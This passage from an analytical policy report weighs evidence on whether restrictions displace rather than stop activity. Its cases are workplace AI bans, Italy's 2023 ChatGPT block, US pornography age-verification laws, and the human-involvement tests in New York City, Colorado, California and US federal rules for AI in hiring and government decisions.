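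Netskope argues that blocking works. Over the year, the number of AI apps it tracked rose from 317 to more than 1,600, but the average number in use at an organisation rose only from six to eight. In the top 1% of organisations, where controls were laxer, it rose from 47 to 89. The comparison is weak because most of the 1,600 apps would have had few users anyway, and organisations that tolerate dozens of apps may employ more enthusiastic staff. The number of apps also doesn't show where blocked users went. Someone who can't open DeepSeek and switches to a personal ChatGPT account doesn't raise the count if her colleagues already use ChatGPT.

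Lifting a ban can also cause trouble. In 2023 Samsung allowed ChatGPT after initially banning it, then discovered that three engineers in its semiconductor division had entered sensitive information. *From human-centered to social-centered artificial intelligence* (2023) recounts that one had shared source code and another had asked ChatGPT for minutes of an internal meeting. The ban may have merely hidden the same behaviour, in which case lifting it did little harm and made the leaks easier to find. But permission may also have encouraged people to paste in material they would otherwise have kept to themselves. One company's experience isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

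Researchers also disagree about how much employers influence AI use in general. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026) finds that workers' skills, the abstractness of their tasks and their say in workplace decisions shape adoption in Europe, which it describes as consistent with German data showing informal, worker-led adoption. It contrasts these results with another survey study, in which employer encouragement was the main predictor of differences between countries. A ban probably displaces much of the use it targets if workers lead adoption, and probably stops more of it if they mostly follow their employer. Italy's national block on ChatGPT in 2023 allows a clearer before-and-after comparison than anything published about a single employer.

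### Why employees leave the approved tier

Research on workplace security offered an explanation long before chatbots. For *The Compliance Budget*, Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008) interviewed 17 employees at two large companies about why they did or did not follow security rules. They concluded that employees weigh the burdens and benefits of compliance, both for themselves and for the organisation, and tolerate only a limited burden. Beyond that limit, the "compliance budget", employees start to break rules they would otherwise have followed.

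The earlier inequality, C > S + p × F, treats each rule separately, but under the compliance budget the burdens add up. Suppose an employee tolerates 30 minutes of security chores a week, and passwords, file encryption and training already take 25. A ten-minute AI approval form puts her over the limit, even though she would have filled it in without complaint if it had been the only demand. Her employer could then reduce the use of personal accounts by simplifying its password rules, without changing its AI policy.

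The budget is a useful metaphor, but nobody has measured it for AI rules. Seventeen interviews can suggest a mechanism but can't show how large its effect is. The survey results fit the idea reasonably well. For example, 60% of respondents in BlackFog's survey agreed that unsanctioned tools were worth the security risk if they helped people work faster or meet deadlines.

BlackFog found that 69% of presidents and C-level executives put speed ahead of privacy or security, compared with 37% of administrative staff. In the Cybernews survey, 93% of executives and senior managers used unapproved tools. Perhaps delays matter more to them because their time is scarcer. But they may also expect no punishment, which would make the expected penalty (p × F) close to zero and explain their behavior without appealing to a budget. Shortening the approval form will have little effect on executives who never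 intended to fill it in.

Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse (2014), in *Learning from "Shadow Security"*, analysed 118 interviews at a large multinational. They found employees who cared about security but thought they could not follow the official policy and still do their jobs. These employees devised their own precautions, usually without the security department's knowledge. The researchers called this shadow security and advised companies to learn from it instead of trying to suppress it.

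With AI, shadow security might mean deleting a client's name before pasting a contract into a personal chatbot. An employee who does this might create much less risk than the example at the start assumed, where each displaced use carried 30 units of risk, three times its original level. But her precautions could fail without her noticing, since the contract's terms may identify the client even without the name.

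It isn't clear how common such care is. In the Cybernews survey, 89% of employees knew AI tools carry risks, yet three-quarters of those using unapproved tools had shared possibly sensitive information. BlackFog found that 27% of employees had shared staff names, pay or performance data with unsanctioned tools. Neither survey established whether people had removed identifying details first, but there is little sign that shadow security is the norm.

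### Whether approved tools draw people back

If employees use personal accounts because compliance is too burdensome, a good approved tool should bring many of them back. In BlackFog's survey, 63% of respondents thought it acceptable to use AI without IT oversight if the company provides no approved option, which gives this idea some support. But the question was hypothetical, and people may well find other justifications once an approved tool exists.

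Netskope's before-and-after data are the best available test. Over the year, the share of AI users on personal apps fell from 78% to 47%, while the share on accounts managed by their organisation rose from 25% to 62%. But the number of AI users in the average organisation tripled. In an organisation that started with 100 AI users, the number on personal apps would have risen from 78 to roughly 141, and the number on managed accounts from 25 to roughly 186.

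| | At the start | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| All AI users | 100 | 300 |
| On personal apps | 78 | 141 |
| On managed accounts | 25 | 186 |
| On both | 4 | 27 |

The share of users on personal apps fell by 31 percentage points, but their number rose by about 80%, so an employer who looked only at the share would think the problem had shrunk.

Netskope's published percentages do not track individuals from one year to the next, so readers cannot tell from them whether anyone switched. All 78 of the original personal users may have kept using personal apps while most newcomers started on managed accounts. Or all 78 may have switched to managed accounts while 141 newcomers started on personal apps. Both would produce the same table, but only the second involves drawing people back to managed accounts.

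Approved accounts may still have prevented a good deal of personal use. If 78% of the 300 users had been on personal apps, there would have been 234 of them instead of 141. But this assumes that all the newcomers would have used AI without a company account, and some probably started only when their employer gave them one. Some of the shift away from personal apps could also be due to enforcement, because the proportion of organisations with real-time controls on data going to personal cloud apps rose from 70% to 77% during the year. And some people could have moved to their phones, where Netskope would not have seen them.

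Approved tools don't completely displace personal ones. The proportion of users who switch between personal and managed accounts rose from 4% to 9%. In Europe it was 15%, even after most users had moved to sanctioned platforms, according to Help Net Security's *European AI adoption hits 99% with regulated data driving most policy violations*. If the two MIT NANDA figures describe the same companies, at least 30% of all companies had both an official subscription and workers using personal tools, which is at least three-quarters of the companies with a subscription.

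Some employees use personal AI accounts because the approved tools aren't good enough. About half of Cybernews's respondents had approved tools, and only a third said those tools fully met their needs. NANDA interviewed a corporate lawyer whose firm had spent $50,000 on a specialised contract-analysis tool. She still used ChatGPT, at $20 a month, for drafting because the purchased tool gave rigid summaries, while ChatGPT let her revise until she had what she wanted.

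Use of enterprise plans also varies within companies. Harmonic found that legal and governance staff did 81% of their AI work on these plans, compared with 39% for sales and marketing and 18% for operations. Legal and governance staff may be more cautious, or companies may have bought them licences first. If licences are the reason, giving operations staff the same access could move a lot of work into the approved tier at little cost.

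*Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* reports on an experiment that randomly gave some workers at dozens of companies access to Microsoft's assistant and compared how they worked with how colleagues who had to wait for it worked. A similar experiment that also recorded visits to personal AI accounts could show how many people return from those accounts when they get a company licence, though researchers would still have to ask participants about AI use on their phones.

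## Italy's block on ChatGPT and US age-verification laws

Government restrictions are easier to study than employers' bans because they start on a public date and stop at a border, so researchers can compare people on either side. Researchers have done this for Italy's block on ChatGPT in spring 2023 and for US state laws that make pornography websites check visitors' ages. Both restrictions led people to look for ways around them, but only the American studies measured how much of the restricted activity continued.

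### What Italy ordered

On 20 March 2023, ChatGPT suffered a data breach involving users' conversations and subscribers' payment details, the news agency AGI reported in *"Raccolta illecita di dati", dal Garante stop a ChatGPT* (2023). Ten days later, the Italian data protection authority ordered OpenAI to temporarily stop processing Italian users' data. According to a summary on Mondaq, the authority found that OpenAI had not clearly told people how it used their data for training and had no adequate legal basis for using it. In a later decision, the authority also restated its concerns that ChatGPT gave out inaccurate personal data and had no age filter, although OpenAI meant it for users over 13 (Garante Privacy, 2024).

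The order applied only to OpenAI, so Italians who still managed to reach ChatGPT were not disobeying it, unlike employees who ignore their company's ban. The authority offered to suspend the order if OpenAI made a list of changes by 30 April, and ChatGPT returned to Italy in late April.

### Did Italian developers produce less?

*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared Italian users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, with users in Austria and France, in a sample of just over 8,000 people. It reported that Italian developers' output fell by around 50% in the first two business days after the block and then recovered.

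The 50% comes from a single measure, the chance that a user publishes a release (a finished version of a program for others to download). Among users who listed a company or other organisation on their profile, the daily chance fell by 1.2 percentage points from about 2.4%. Releases are so rare that the standard error is consistent with a fall of anywhere from about 9% to 91%. Three broader measures of activity showed no significant change, and users who listed no organisation showed no significant change on any measure. Releases were close to normal over the next three business days.

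A year later the same economists replaced the paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which used a sample of over 36,000 users, added Spain to the comparison group and found no significant change in overall output. Less experienced users, whose accounts dated from 2017 or later, became about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two business days of the block, and projects accepted more of their edits. Experienced users resolved slightly fewer reported problems. The 50% figure should no longer be quoted as the block's effect on Italian developers.

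In 2023 Kreitmeir and Raschky suggested that developers had lost time looking for a way around the block. They later wrote that ChatGPT may have been giving beginners faulty code, or merely distracting them. Neither version can establish displacement, because output would return to normal whether developers got back into ChatGPT, switched to GitHub Copilot (a coding assistant that stayed available), or had never relied on ChatGPT much.

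### Italian searches for a way around

A virtual private network (VPN) sends a user's traffic through a server elsewhere, so websites see the server's location instead of the user's. Kreitmeir and Raschky used a method called synthetic control to compare Google searches about VPNs in Italy with those in other EU countries. The method combines data from places without a restriction to build a stand-in that closely matches the restricted place's record before the restriction began. The gap between the two afterwards is the restriction's estimated effect.

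On 3 April, the first working day of the block, VPN searches in Italy were 52.2 points above the stand-in, and over the week they averaged 20.6 points above it. These are points on Google's index, which only compares interest in a topic with its level at other times. Kreitmeir and Raschky call them percentage points, but they don't measure the share of Italian searches that were about VPNs.

The rise faded within days. The economists think people found a way in and stopped searching, but some may have given up, and others may only have been curious after reading the news. The economists had no daily figures on VPN use, but they did have user numbers for Tor, a network that conceals where a connection comes from. The number of Italians using Tor's unlisted entry points, known as bridges, rose by roughly 9% over the week, while use of its ordinary entry points barely changed. This is weak support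 for their explanation, because a bridge hides Tor from the user's own network but not from the website, so it isn't obvious why someone trying to reach ChatGPT would want one.

Italy's block has a clear start date and a good comparison group, but nobody measured how many Italians kept using ChatGPT, so displacement there, though likely, is unconfirmed.

### Two similar sites, one with age checks

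The US laws come closer than Italy's block to a test of risk tiers. Louisiana's law, in force since January 2023, requires websites to verify users' age if more than a third of their material is pornographic. They must do so with government identification or through a commercial service. The Supreme Court upheld Texas's law in June 2025, and *Adequately Tailoring Age Verification Regulations* (2026) counted 25 states with active laws by January 2026.

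Pornhub, the largest pornography site, checked ages in Louisiana and blocked all visitors from nearly every other state that passed an age-verification law. XVideos, its largest rival, is based in the Czech Republic and carried on as before. The two sites are free and work in much the same way, so a viewer could switch in a few seconds from the site that followed the law to one that ignored it.

*Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* (Lang, Listyg and colleagues, 2025) used synthetic control to compare Google searches in states with and without these laws. The researchers first registered their hypotheses in May 2023, when only the laws in Louisiana and Utah had taken effect. Registering in advance makes it harder for researchers to pick whichever result looks best.

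| Search term | Change over three months |
|---|---|
| Pornhub | −51% |
| XVideos | +48.1% |
| VPN | +23.6% |
| "Porn" | +4.3% |

The journal version, *Age Verification and Public Adaptation* (2026), has the same estimates for the two sites and for VPNs. Lang and colleagues also recalculated the results in 3,200 variations, changing the start date, the statistical method and the states included. Searches for Pornhub fell in 98% of those variations, and searches for XVideos rose in 98.6%. The VPN result was less stable, with a rise in 81%. Every exception came from dating a law by its passage instead of the day it took effect.

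They departed from the registered plan by dropping several search terms and a planned placebo test, and by ending the data in October 2024 to have results before the Supreme Court ruled. These changes are unlikely to have altered the direction of the main findings because the effects are so large.

XVideos picked up about 31% of the searches that Pornhub lost. The percentage changes in the first two rows of the table are similar in size, but Pornhub had started with about three times as many searches. For every 300 searches for Pornhub and 100 for XVideos before a law, Pornhub lost 153 and XVideos gained 48. Searches for the two sites together fell by about a quarter.

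That 31% measures searches, not visits, so it isn't a displacement rate. Worldwide, searches for each site track its traffic fairly well, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.81, but people who use bookmarks don't search. The two sites also make up only about 40% of the market. VPNs are a bigger problem, because Google assigns a search to the place where the connection appears to be. If a viewer in Utah uses a VPN that puts her in Colorado, her searches disappear from Utah's figures, just as they would if she had stopped watching.

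### From searches to minutes

Brown, Davis and Pope (2026), in *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?*, avoided this problem by using browsing records from about 550,000 American devices whose owners had agreed to install tracking software. The records assign each device to its owner's registered home, so a visit through a VPN still counts in the right state. The economists compared devices in 15 states with new laws against devices in states where Pornhub was still available.

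Before the laws, the average device spent 4.68 minutes a week on the 25 most popular adult sites. Almost half of that, 2.29 minutes, went to sites that never complied, so the laws did not affect it. The other 2.39 minutes went to sites that restricted access, and by the second month that time had been split as follows.

| What happened to time on complying sites | Minutes a week | Share |
|---|---|---|
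| Continued on complying sites | 1.41 | 59% |
| Moved to non-complying sites | 0.49 | 21% |
| Stopped | 0.49 | 21% |

Brown and colleagues attribute the first row to VPNs. A viewer whose VPN makes her appear to be in a state without an age-verification law has moved to a less regulated tier while staying on the same website. If they are right, 1.90 of the 2.39 minutes continued under lighter rules, and the displacement rate is about 0.8.

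The data do not show who used a VPN, so the economists inferred it from time spent on sites that should have been inaccessible. The inference is reasonable for Pornhub, because the site had closed in 14 of the 15 states and yet 46% of the time spent there continued. But their estimates imply that Pornhub accounts for 0.64 of the 1.41 minutes. The remaining 0.77 were spent on other complying sites, some of which admitted adults who proved their age. Brown and colleagues expect such lawful visits to matter little because Pornhub had the vast majority of time on complying sites, but its share in their own baseline was 59%.

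If all of those 0.77 minutes were lawful, they would never have left the stricter tier, and 1.13 of the 1.62 minutes that did leave would have continued elsewhere, a displacement rate of 0.70. A range of 0.7 to 0.8 therefore seems fair for these viewers, more than twice the estimate based on searches for XVideos alone.

Total time on adult sites, including more than 200,000 smaller ones, still fell by about 8%. Use did not detectably shift to obscure sites outside the top 25, contrary to a common warning about these laws. Nearly all the time that users moved to other sites went to XVideos and XNXX, two large sites run by the same company.

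The panel contains only adults, but the laws are meant to protect children. An adult who uses a VPN because she doesn't want to upload her driving licence has avoided the age check without defeating the laws' purpose. Evidence on minors is indirect and contradictory. People aged 18 to 24 cut back less than those aged 25 to 44, which suggests that teenagers might also cut back less, but use fell more on computers in households with children than in those without. The records also leave out private browsing, which may account for many visits to the sites the laws cover.

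Pornhub stayed open in Louisiana, where the state's system told it only that a visitor was an adult, not who she was. Searches for Pornhub still fell by about 35 points on Google's index, almost exactly the average for all the states with laws. VPN searches rose by only three to five points, compared with 13 across the states, and the increase was too small to distinguish from chance. The less intrusive check may have reduced interest in VPNs, but it did little to keep people searching for Pornhub. Louisiana is only one state, and it was the first to act, so the difference may have other causes.

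The evidence from Britain's age checks, mandatory since July 2025, is weaker. Techdirt's *UK Age Verification Data Confirms What Critics Always Predicted* (2025) cites a Washington Post analysis of 90 adult sites in which all 14 without age checks gained British traffic. This is consistent with users moving to sites without checks, but those gains would have to be compared with the losses elsewhere to support the "mass migration" in Techdirt's headline. *No, UK porn use was not halved by age verification*, from a trade body for companies that sell age checks, disputes reports of a dramatic fall in use, but its estimates come from asking chatbots.

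### How far this carries over to workplaces and firms

Of the cases that have been measured, the American one most closely resembles a move to the least governed AI tier. Viewers could switch to similar sites that didn't check ages, and researchers had data on both kinds of site before and after each law, with other states for comparison. An employer who counts only log-ins to the company chatbot, like someone who has only Pornhub's figures, cannot tell whether users have moved to a less governed alternative.

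The rate of 0.7 to 0.8 should not be applied to workplaces. Viewers who got around the age checks had little reason to fear punishment, whereas an employee can lose her job, so p × F in the earlier inequality is higher for her, which should reduce displacement. But switching may be easier for her, because she needs only her own phone to get around a company ban. Italy's block also covered personal accounts, so Italians needed a special tool to reach ChatGPT. Kreitmeir and Raschky note that many organisations prohibit VPNs and Tor on their devices and networks, so people would use these tools mainly on private devices at home.

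AI suppliers resemble the websites more than the viewers, and the websites responded to enforcement as well as to the law. The Texas law took effect in September 2023, but Pornhub stayed open there until March 2024, about two weeks after the state's attorney general sued its parent company. Brown and colleagues conjecture that Pornhub withdrew partly because it was prominent and already under scrutiny, while its foreign rivals relied on being hard to sue. If AI suppliers behave similarly, a stricter tier will push users towards the suppliers that are hardest for regulators to reach. But a company buying hiring software signs a contract and may have to answer for the tool in court, so it has more reason than a pornography viewer to avoid a supplier that ignores the law.

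Some lawmakers are discussing bans on VPNs to make age checks effective, according to *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (2026). Such bans could also disrupt companies, which routinely use VPNs to let employees connect to their internal systems.

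## New York City's hiring-algorithm law and employers' power to decide whether it applies

New York City's Local Law 144, which regulates hiring software, applies only if an employer gives the software's output enough weight. The employer makes that judgement first, and outsiders can rarely check it, whereas anyone can visit a website to check whether its content brings it under the age-verification laws. Researchers have counted the employers that publish what Local Law 144 requires, but they can't tell from such a count how many of the others are breaking the law.

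### What the law requires

The city enacted the law in late 2021 and began enforcing it on 5 July 2023. It was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial hiring algorithms. An employer that uses a covered tool to hire or promote people must have an independent auditor examine it every year, post a summary of the results on its website, and tell candidates about the tool. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports fines of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

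The audit compares how the tool treats candidates of different sexes and races. If the tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's rate divided by the men's gives an "impact ratio" of 0.8. Under a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule, US regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool without breaking this law, though it might well be breaking federal discrimination law.

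### How much weight makes a tool "substantial"

The statute, as quoted by the law firm Paul Hastings, covers software whose scores, classifications or recommendations employers use to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". A broad reading of "substantially assist" could include any score that recruiters regularly consult. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, chose a narrower reading. CIO Dive reports that the department proposed a rule in September 2022, revised it that December and made further changes after a second public hearing in January 2023.

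Under the final rule, a score substantially assists a decision only if the employer relies on nothing else, gives the score more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including human judgement. An employer can therefore give a score more weight and have the tool fall outside the law. For example, a tool is covered if the employer gives its score 40% of the weight, and interviews and references 30% each. If the employer drops references and weights the score and the interview at 50% each, the tool is no longer covered.

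*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) summarises an analysis of public comments that concluded industry lobbying helped shape the definition. Such lobbying can have the same effect as restructuring a product to fit a lower tier, without any change to the product.

Two employers can therefore use identical software and have different duties. The law firm Fisher Phillips, in *New York Lawmakers Aim to Close Loopholes*, explains that employers whose managers play the predominant role in decisions can properly say that the law doesn't cover them. An employer that meets this standard by having managers read applications closely relies less on the algorithm, which is arguably a good result, but one that only rewrites its description of the process relies on the algorithm as much as before.

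### What 155 students found

In October and November 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell students search for audits and notices from 391 employers. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, about as long as a dedicated applicant might. After checking the students' results and writing to employers, the researchers had 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Only 11 employers had posted both. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit and 12 had posted a notice.

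The audit rate of about 5% may be too high for employers in general, because the researchers drew part of their sample from employers they already knew had posted audits. The notice rate may be too low, because employers may send the notice by email or post, and the students did not apply for any jobs and so would not have received it that way.

The public can't tell whether an employer without a report is violating the law or outside it, which Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". An employer with no audit online might not use a covered tool, might not know about the law, might still be looking for an auditor, or might have put the report somewhere that a student couldn't find in half an hour. The share of covered employers that had posted an audit could be anywhere from about 5%, if all 267 used covered tools, to 100%, if only the 14 with audits did.

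By early November 2024, Gerchick and colleagues had spent hundreds of hours searching for audits and had found 44 reports covering 116 audits. They found audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, while over 98% of those companies used applicant tracking software, according to an industry report. The gap is suspicious, but it can't be treated as a violation rate, because some tracking software only stores and sorts applications, and some of these companies may use scoring tools without giving the scores enough weight to fall under the rule.

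The published audits are also a poor guide to how fair the tools are. Many lack demographic data for some applicants, and Gerchick and colleagues show that tools could often fall below the four-fifths threshold once the missing data is accounted for. Employers also replaced old audits with new ones at the same web address, so only people who had saved the old audits could compare results across years.

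### What the state's auditors found

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the handling of complaints and the accuracy of compliance reviews, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

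RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations where the city had found one. Nobody has proved these violations, and one company could account for several of them. Still, the difference is too large for a few borderline cases to explain.

Applicants who tried to complain might not have got far either. N'dure's guide for employers reports that 311, the city's information line, misrouted 75% of the test calls that the Comptroller's staff made about hiring tools. These errors matter because the department mostly waits for complaints. Applicants also have little reason to complain about a tool that the employer never mentioned. The Comptroller's newsletter, reposted by the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025), said the department had particular trouble spotting violations when employers did not disclose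 their use of AI or post audits.

The city has promised improvements, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. More inspections would help, but inspectors would still have to find out how much weight each employer gives a score.

### Why so few employers publish

Some employers have no tool that the law covers. *Null Compliance* reports replies from 26 employers, 23 of which said the law did not apply to them. They could have meant that they used no software or that they had decided their software fell outside the rule. Another employer said it used such tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for New York jobs. This is one of the few documented cases of a company stopping an activity instead of moving it, although the company may just have kept the tools for its other offices.

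Other employers may have misread the rule in good faith. Whether it applies depends on how much weight they give a tool's output, which many of them have probably never written down. One employer posted a full audit under a long disclaimer saying that its tool was not covered, which is hard to explain as an attempt to avoid publishing. Several others told applicants that they did not rely *solely* on automated tools, as if that exempted them, but the rule also covers a score that outweighs every other criterion. Employers trying to hide their tools would probably not have mentioned them.

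Good faith does not easily explain why some employers commission an audit and then withhold it. In a companion study to *Null Compliance*, several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit of a covered system and then declined to post it. Wright and colleagues suggest that lawyers may consider it less risky to post nothing than to publish evidence that could be used in a discrimination suit. The published results fit this explanation. Only nine of 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8, yet auditors said that many, if not most, tools on the market violate the four-fifths rule. One employer took down an audit that showed ratios below 0.8 in two demographic areas, though the employer may have stopped using the tool in New York.

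The auditors were describing their clients' behaviour, and the motive is partly a guess. Staying silent isn't obviously cheaper, either. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum fine at $547,500 a year, or $1,500 a day. They argue that federal or private suits can cost much more, but the federal settlement they cite, over software that rejected older applicants, was $365,000. The advice to stay silent makes the most sense if the city is unlikely to impose its fines.

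The Comptroller's findings suggest that this carried little risk. If all 17 possible violations were real, the department had caught only about 6% of the violations in that group. In the earlier inequality, C > S + p × F, a detection rate of 6% and a fine of $547,500 give an expected penalty of about $33,000 a year. The true penalty could be far lower, since the department doesn't check every employer and doesn't have to impose the maximum fine. It could also be higher, because the law doesn't specify whether violations count per tool, per applicant or per job posting.

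Weak enforcement means employers risk little by staying silent, but they still need a reason to do so, such as the price of an audit or the fear of a lawsuit. The combination of weak enforcement and such a motive is the most convincing explanation for why some employers withheld finished audits. The evidence doesn't favour any single explanation for the much larger number that never commissioned one.

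The displacement rate is unknown because there is no reliable figure for how many employers used covered tools before July 2023. Without that figure, nobody can say how many later dropped the tools, gave them less weight, or merely described them differently. Displacement is suspected, but the law's design makes it unusually hard to confirm.

### Reviewers in name only

A human-involvement test makes coverage depend on how much an AI output, rather than a person, determines a decision. Examples include New York's rule and the "principal basis" test used by US federal agencies. Critics usually object that an employer can put a person between the software and the decision without changing any decisions.

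Suppose a tool wrongly rejects 100 qualified applicants. If a reviewer reads their CVs and reverses half of the rejections, 50 errors remain. If the reviewer instead trusts the tool and reverses only two, 98 remain. In both cases the employer can truthfully say that a person made the final decision, but in the second the risk has hardly changed. It could rise if the employer drops its bias audit because it now has a reviewer.

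How closely real recruiters resemble the second reviewer depends on how often they accept AI advice when it is wrong. The two New York studies don't show this because they examined published documents, not recruiters at work. A direct test would give recruiters the same CVs with no score, with a sound score and with a deliberately wrong one, then count how often the wrong score changed their choice. A nominal reviewer leaves the risk unchanged almost by definition, but without such a test in a particular workplace, we don't know how many of its reviewers are nominal.

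Under the wording of New York's rule, a hiring tool is covered when a recruiter accepts every ranking without considering anything else, because the employer is then relying solely on the ranking. The rule is weak here because only the employer knows whether the recruiter considered anything else.

Wright and colleagues would have the law cover any system that produces a score or ranking from applicants' data, however the employer claims to use it. Whether the law applies would then be much easier to check. But employers would no longer have an incentive to rely less on the software, and Wright and colleagues acknowledge that creating this incentive may be one purpose of the current rule. Losing that incentive seems acceptable, because recruiters' reliance on scores is so hard to verify and the law's main requirement is only an annual audit.

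### Colorado's presumption

Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law, which regulated "high-risk" AI systems, before it took effect. The new law, signed on 14 May 2026, regulates automated tools that "materially influence" consequential decisions about people in areas such as hiring, lending and housing. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

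An employer will have to tell applicants when it uses a covered tool. If it rejects someone, it will have 30 days to explain the tool's role, and the applicant can ask for human review where this is commercially reasonable. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* requires the reviewer to have training and the power to override the decision, to consider the primary evidence, and not to "default to the system output". These requirements apply to reviews after a rejection and don't determine whether the law covers a tool. Coverage depends on material influence, which requires the output to be more than a trivial ("de minimis") factor and to affect the outcome.

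The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) offers two versions of that test. Under Standard 1, an output is de minimis only if its impact is trifling, trivial or incidental. Standard 2 would exempt more tools, because an output is de minimis if it isn't a substantial factor, and it may qualify if other information played a significantly larger role.

Unlike New York's rule, both versions presume that a tool's output about a person materially influenced a decision if the decision-maker saw the output and the decision was consistent with it. Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* points out that a recruiter who looks at a ranked list and hires from the top would trigger this presumption. The employer can try to rebut it with evidence.

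The attorney general's interim draft of 6 October 2026 adopted Standard 2 and kept the presumption. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, welcomed the standard but objected to the presumption. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) argues on the Chamber's behalf that the presumption confuses correlation with causation, because a trained reviewer may independently reach the same conclusion as the tool. The objection is fair, because a recruiter and a tool that both assess candidates well will often agree, and each agreement would count against the employer.

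But the employer is also best placed to show what happened, and can do so easily. Standard 1 gave the example of a decision-maker who records her judgement before she sees the tool's output. That record is good evidence against over-reliance, because a score she hasn't seen can't have swayed her. The Chamber would prefer a test based on the reviewer's authority, knowledge of the subject and independent review of the information. But authority and knowledge show only that she *could* have disagreed with the tool, and independent review is hard to verify afterwards.

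The presumption won't solve New York's other problem, because the attorney general can only apply it to tools he knows about, and an employer that decides its tool isn't covered has no duty to tell applicants about it. Crenshaw also quotes the attorney general's plan to focus enforcement at first on "egregious and intentional violations", which may reassure employers that don't disclose their tools. Consumer groups including EPIC have asked for stronger rules, and the attorney general must adopt final rules by 1 January.

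### California's narrower test

California's rules on automated decisions take effect on the same day. They apply only if a business uses a tool's output to make a significant decision "without human involvement", according to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026). A person counts as involved only if they know how to interpret the output, review and analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. The rules also exempt most smaller businesses, whereas Colorado's law has no size threshold.

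For a large employer that ranks applicants with software, the three tests would probably give the results below. The Colorado column uses the October draft and assumes the decision matched the ranking.

| How the employer uses the ranking | New York City | Colorado | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| The software rejects low scorers and nobody looks | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| A recruiter approves the ranking without reading CVs | Covered | Presumed covered | Covered |
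| A qualified recruiter reads the CVs and gives the ranking and her own view equal weight | Not covered | Presumed covered, and hard to rebut | Not covered |
| A qualified recruiter records her choice before seeing the ranking | Not covered | Presumed covered, but easy to rebut | Not covered |

Employers in the second and third rows look much the same to outsiders. In New York and California, an employer in the second row can escape its duties by claiming to be in the third, but that claim would help it little in Colorado.

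An earlier draft of California's test also covered tools that "substantially facilitate" human decisions, but the state's privacy agency cut this in 2025, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. Consumer Watchdog's *CA Privacy Agency OKs Watered Down Algorithmic Regulations* warns that companies may now claim exemption by having people monitor decisions "in name only". Under the three-part test, a reviewer who analyses nothing doesn't count as involved, but the business is still the first to judge whether its own reviewers qualify.

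The agency estimated that the revised draft would cut the cost of the automated-decision rules by 83%, according to the National Law Review. IAPP's *CPPA board finalizes long-awaited ADMT, risk assessment rules* reports that the projected ten-year cost of the whole package, which also covers matters such as risk assessments, fell from $10 billion to $4.8 billion. These figures don't show how many firms the narrower wording released, since the total also falls when a firm stays covered but has less to do. Even a count of released firms would not measure displacement, because those firms left the stricter tier when the agency moved its boundary, without having to change their software or their hiring.

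## US federal agencies and the high-impact label

The US federal government applies a human-involvement test to its own AI. Agencies decide which of their uses are "high-impact" and publish their decisions, so outsiders can see when a label changes. Outsiders can't see this for private employers in New York. In April 2026, when a compliance deadline arrived, some agencies removed the label from systems they continued to use.

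### What the label requires

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees how agencies are run, set the rules in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memo known as M-25-21. Under the memo, AI is high-impact when its output serves as "a principal basis" for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. This includes effects on people's access to jobs, credit, housing and government services.

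The memo lists 15 categories of use that it presumes to be high-impact, such as identifying criminal suspects, diagnosing patients, detecting benefit fraud and screening job applicants. An agency can rebut the presumption if an official explains in writing to its chief AI officer why the use doesn't meet the definition. The presumption is also limited because it covers only AI that "serves as a principal basis" for a decision, and whether the AI does so is usually the point in dispute.

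Agencies must follow seven minimum practices for high-impact uses. They have to test the AI before deployment, assess its impact, monitor it, train its operators, provide human oversight, offer people a human review or appeal, and take feedback from users and the public. The impact assessment must include a review by someone at the agency who did not help develop the system. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document these practices, and had to stop using any high-impact AI that did not meet the requirements.

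A chief AI officer can waive a practice that would increase risk overall or unacceptably impede critical operations. The waiver requires a written risk assessment of the particular system, a report to OMB within 30 days and annual recertification. Small, temporary pilots are exempt if the chief AI officer certifies them. *Who Governs Government AI?* (Langevin, 2026) identifies this exemption as new in this memo.

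Deciding that a use isn't high-impact takes less work than a waiver. If the use is in one of the 15 categories, the agency must write an explanation, which OMB sees on request, and publish a summary. For any other use, the memo doesn't require a written explanation. This may be why waivers are rare. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* found that the Department of Energy was one of the few agencies using one, for a document-search tool at Los Alamos. The department had labelled that tool not high-impact, so it shouldn't have needed a waiver.

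### What agencies did at the deadline

FedScoop asked 28 agencies how they had prepared and compared their updated inventories with earlier ones.

| Agency | Change around the deadline | Does the use continue? |
|---|---|---|
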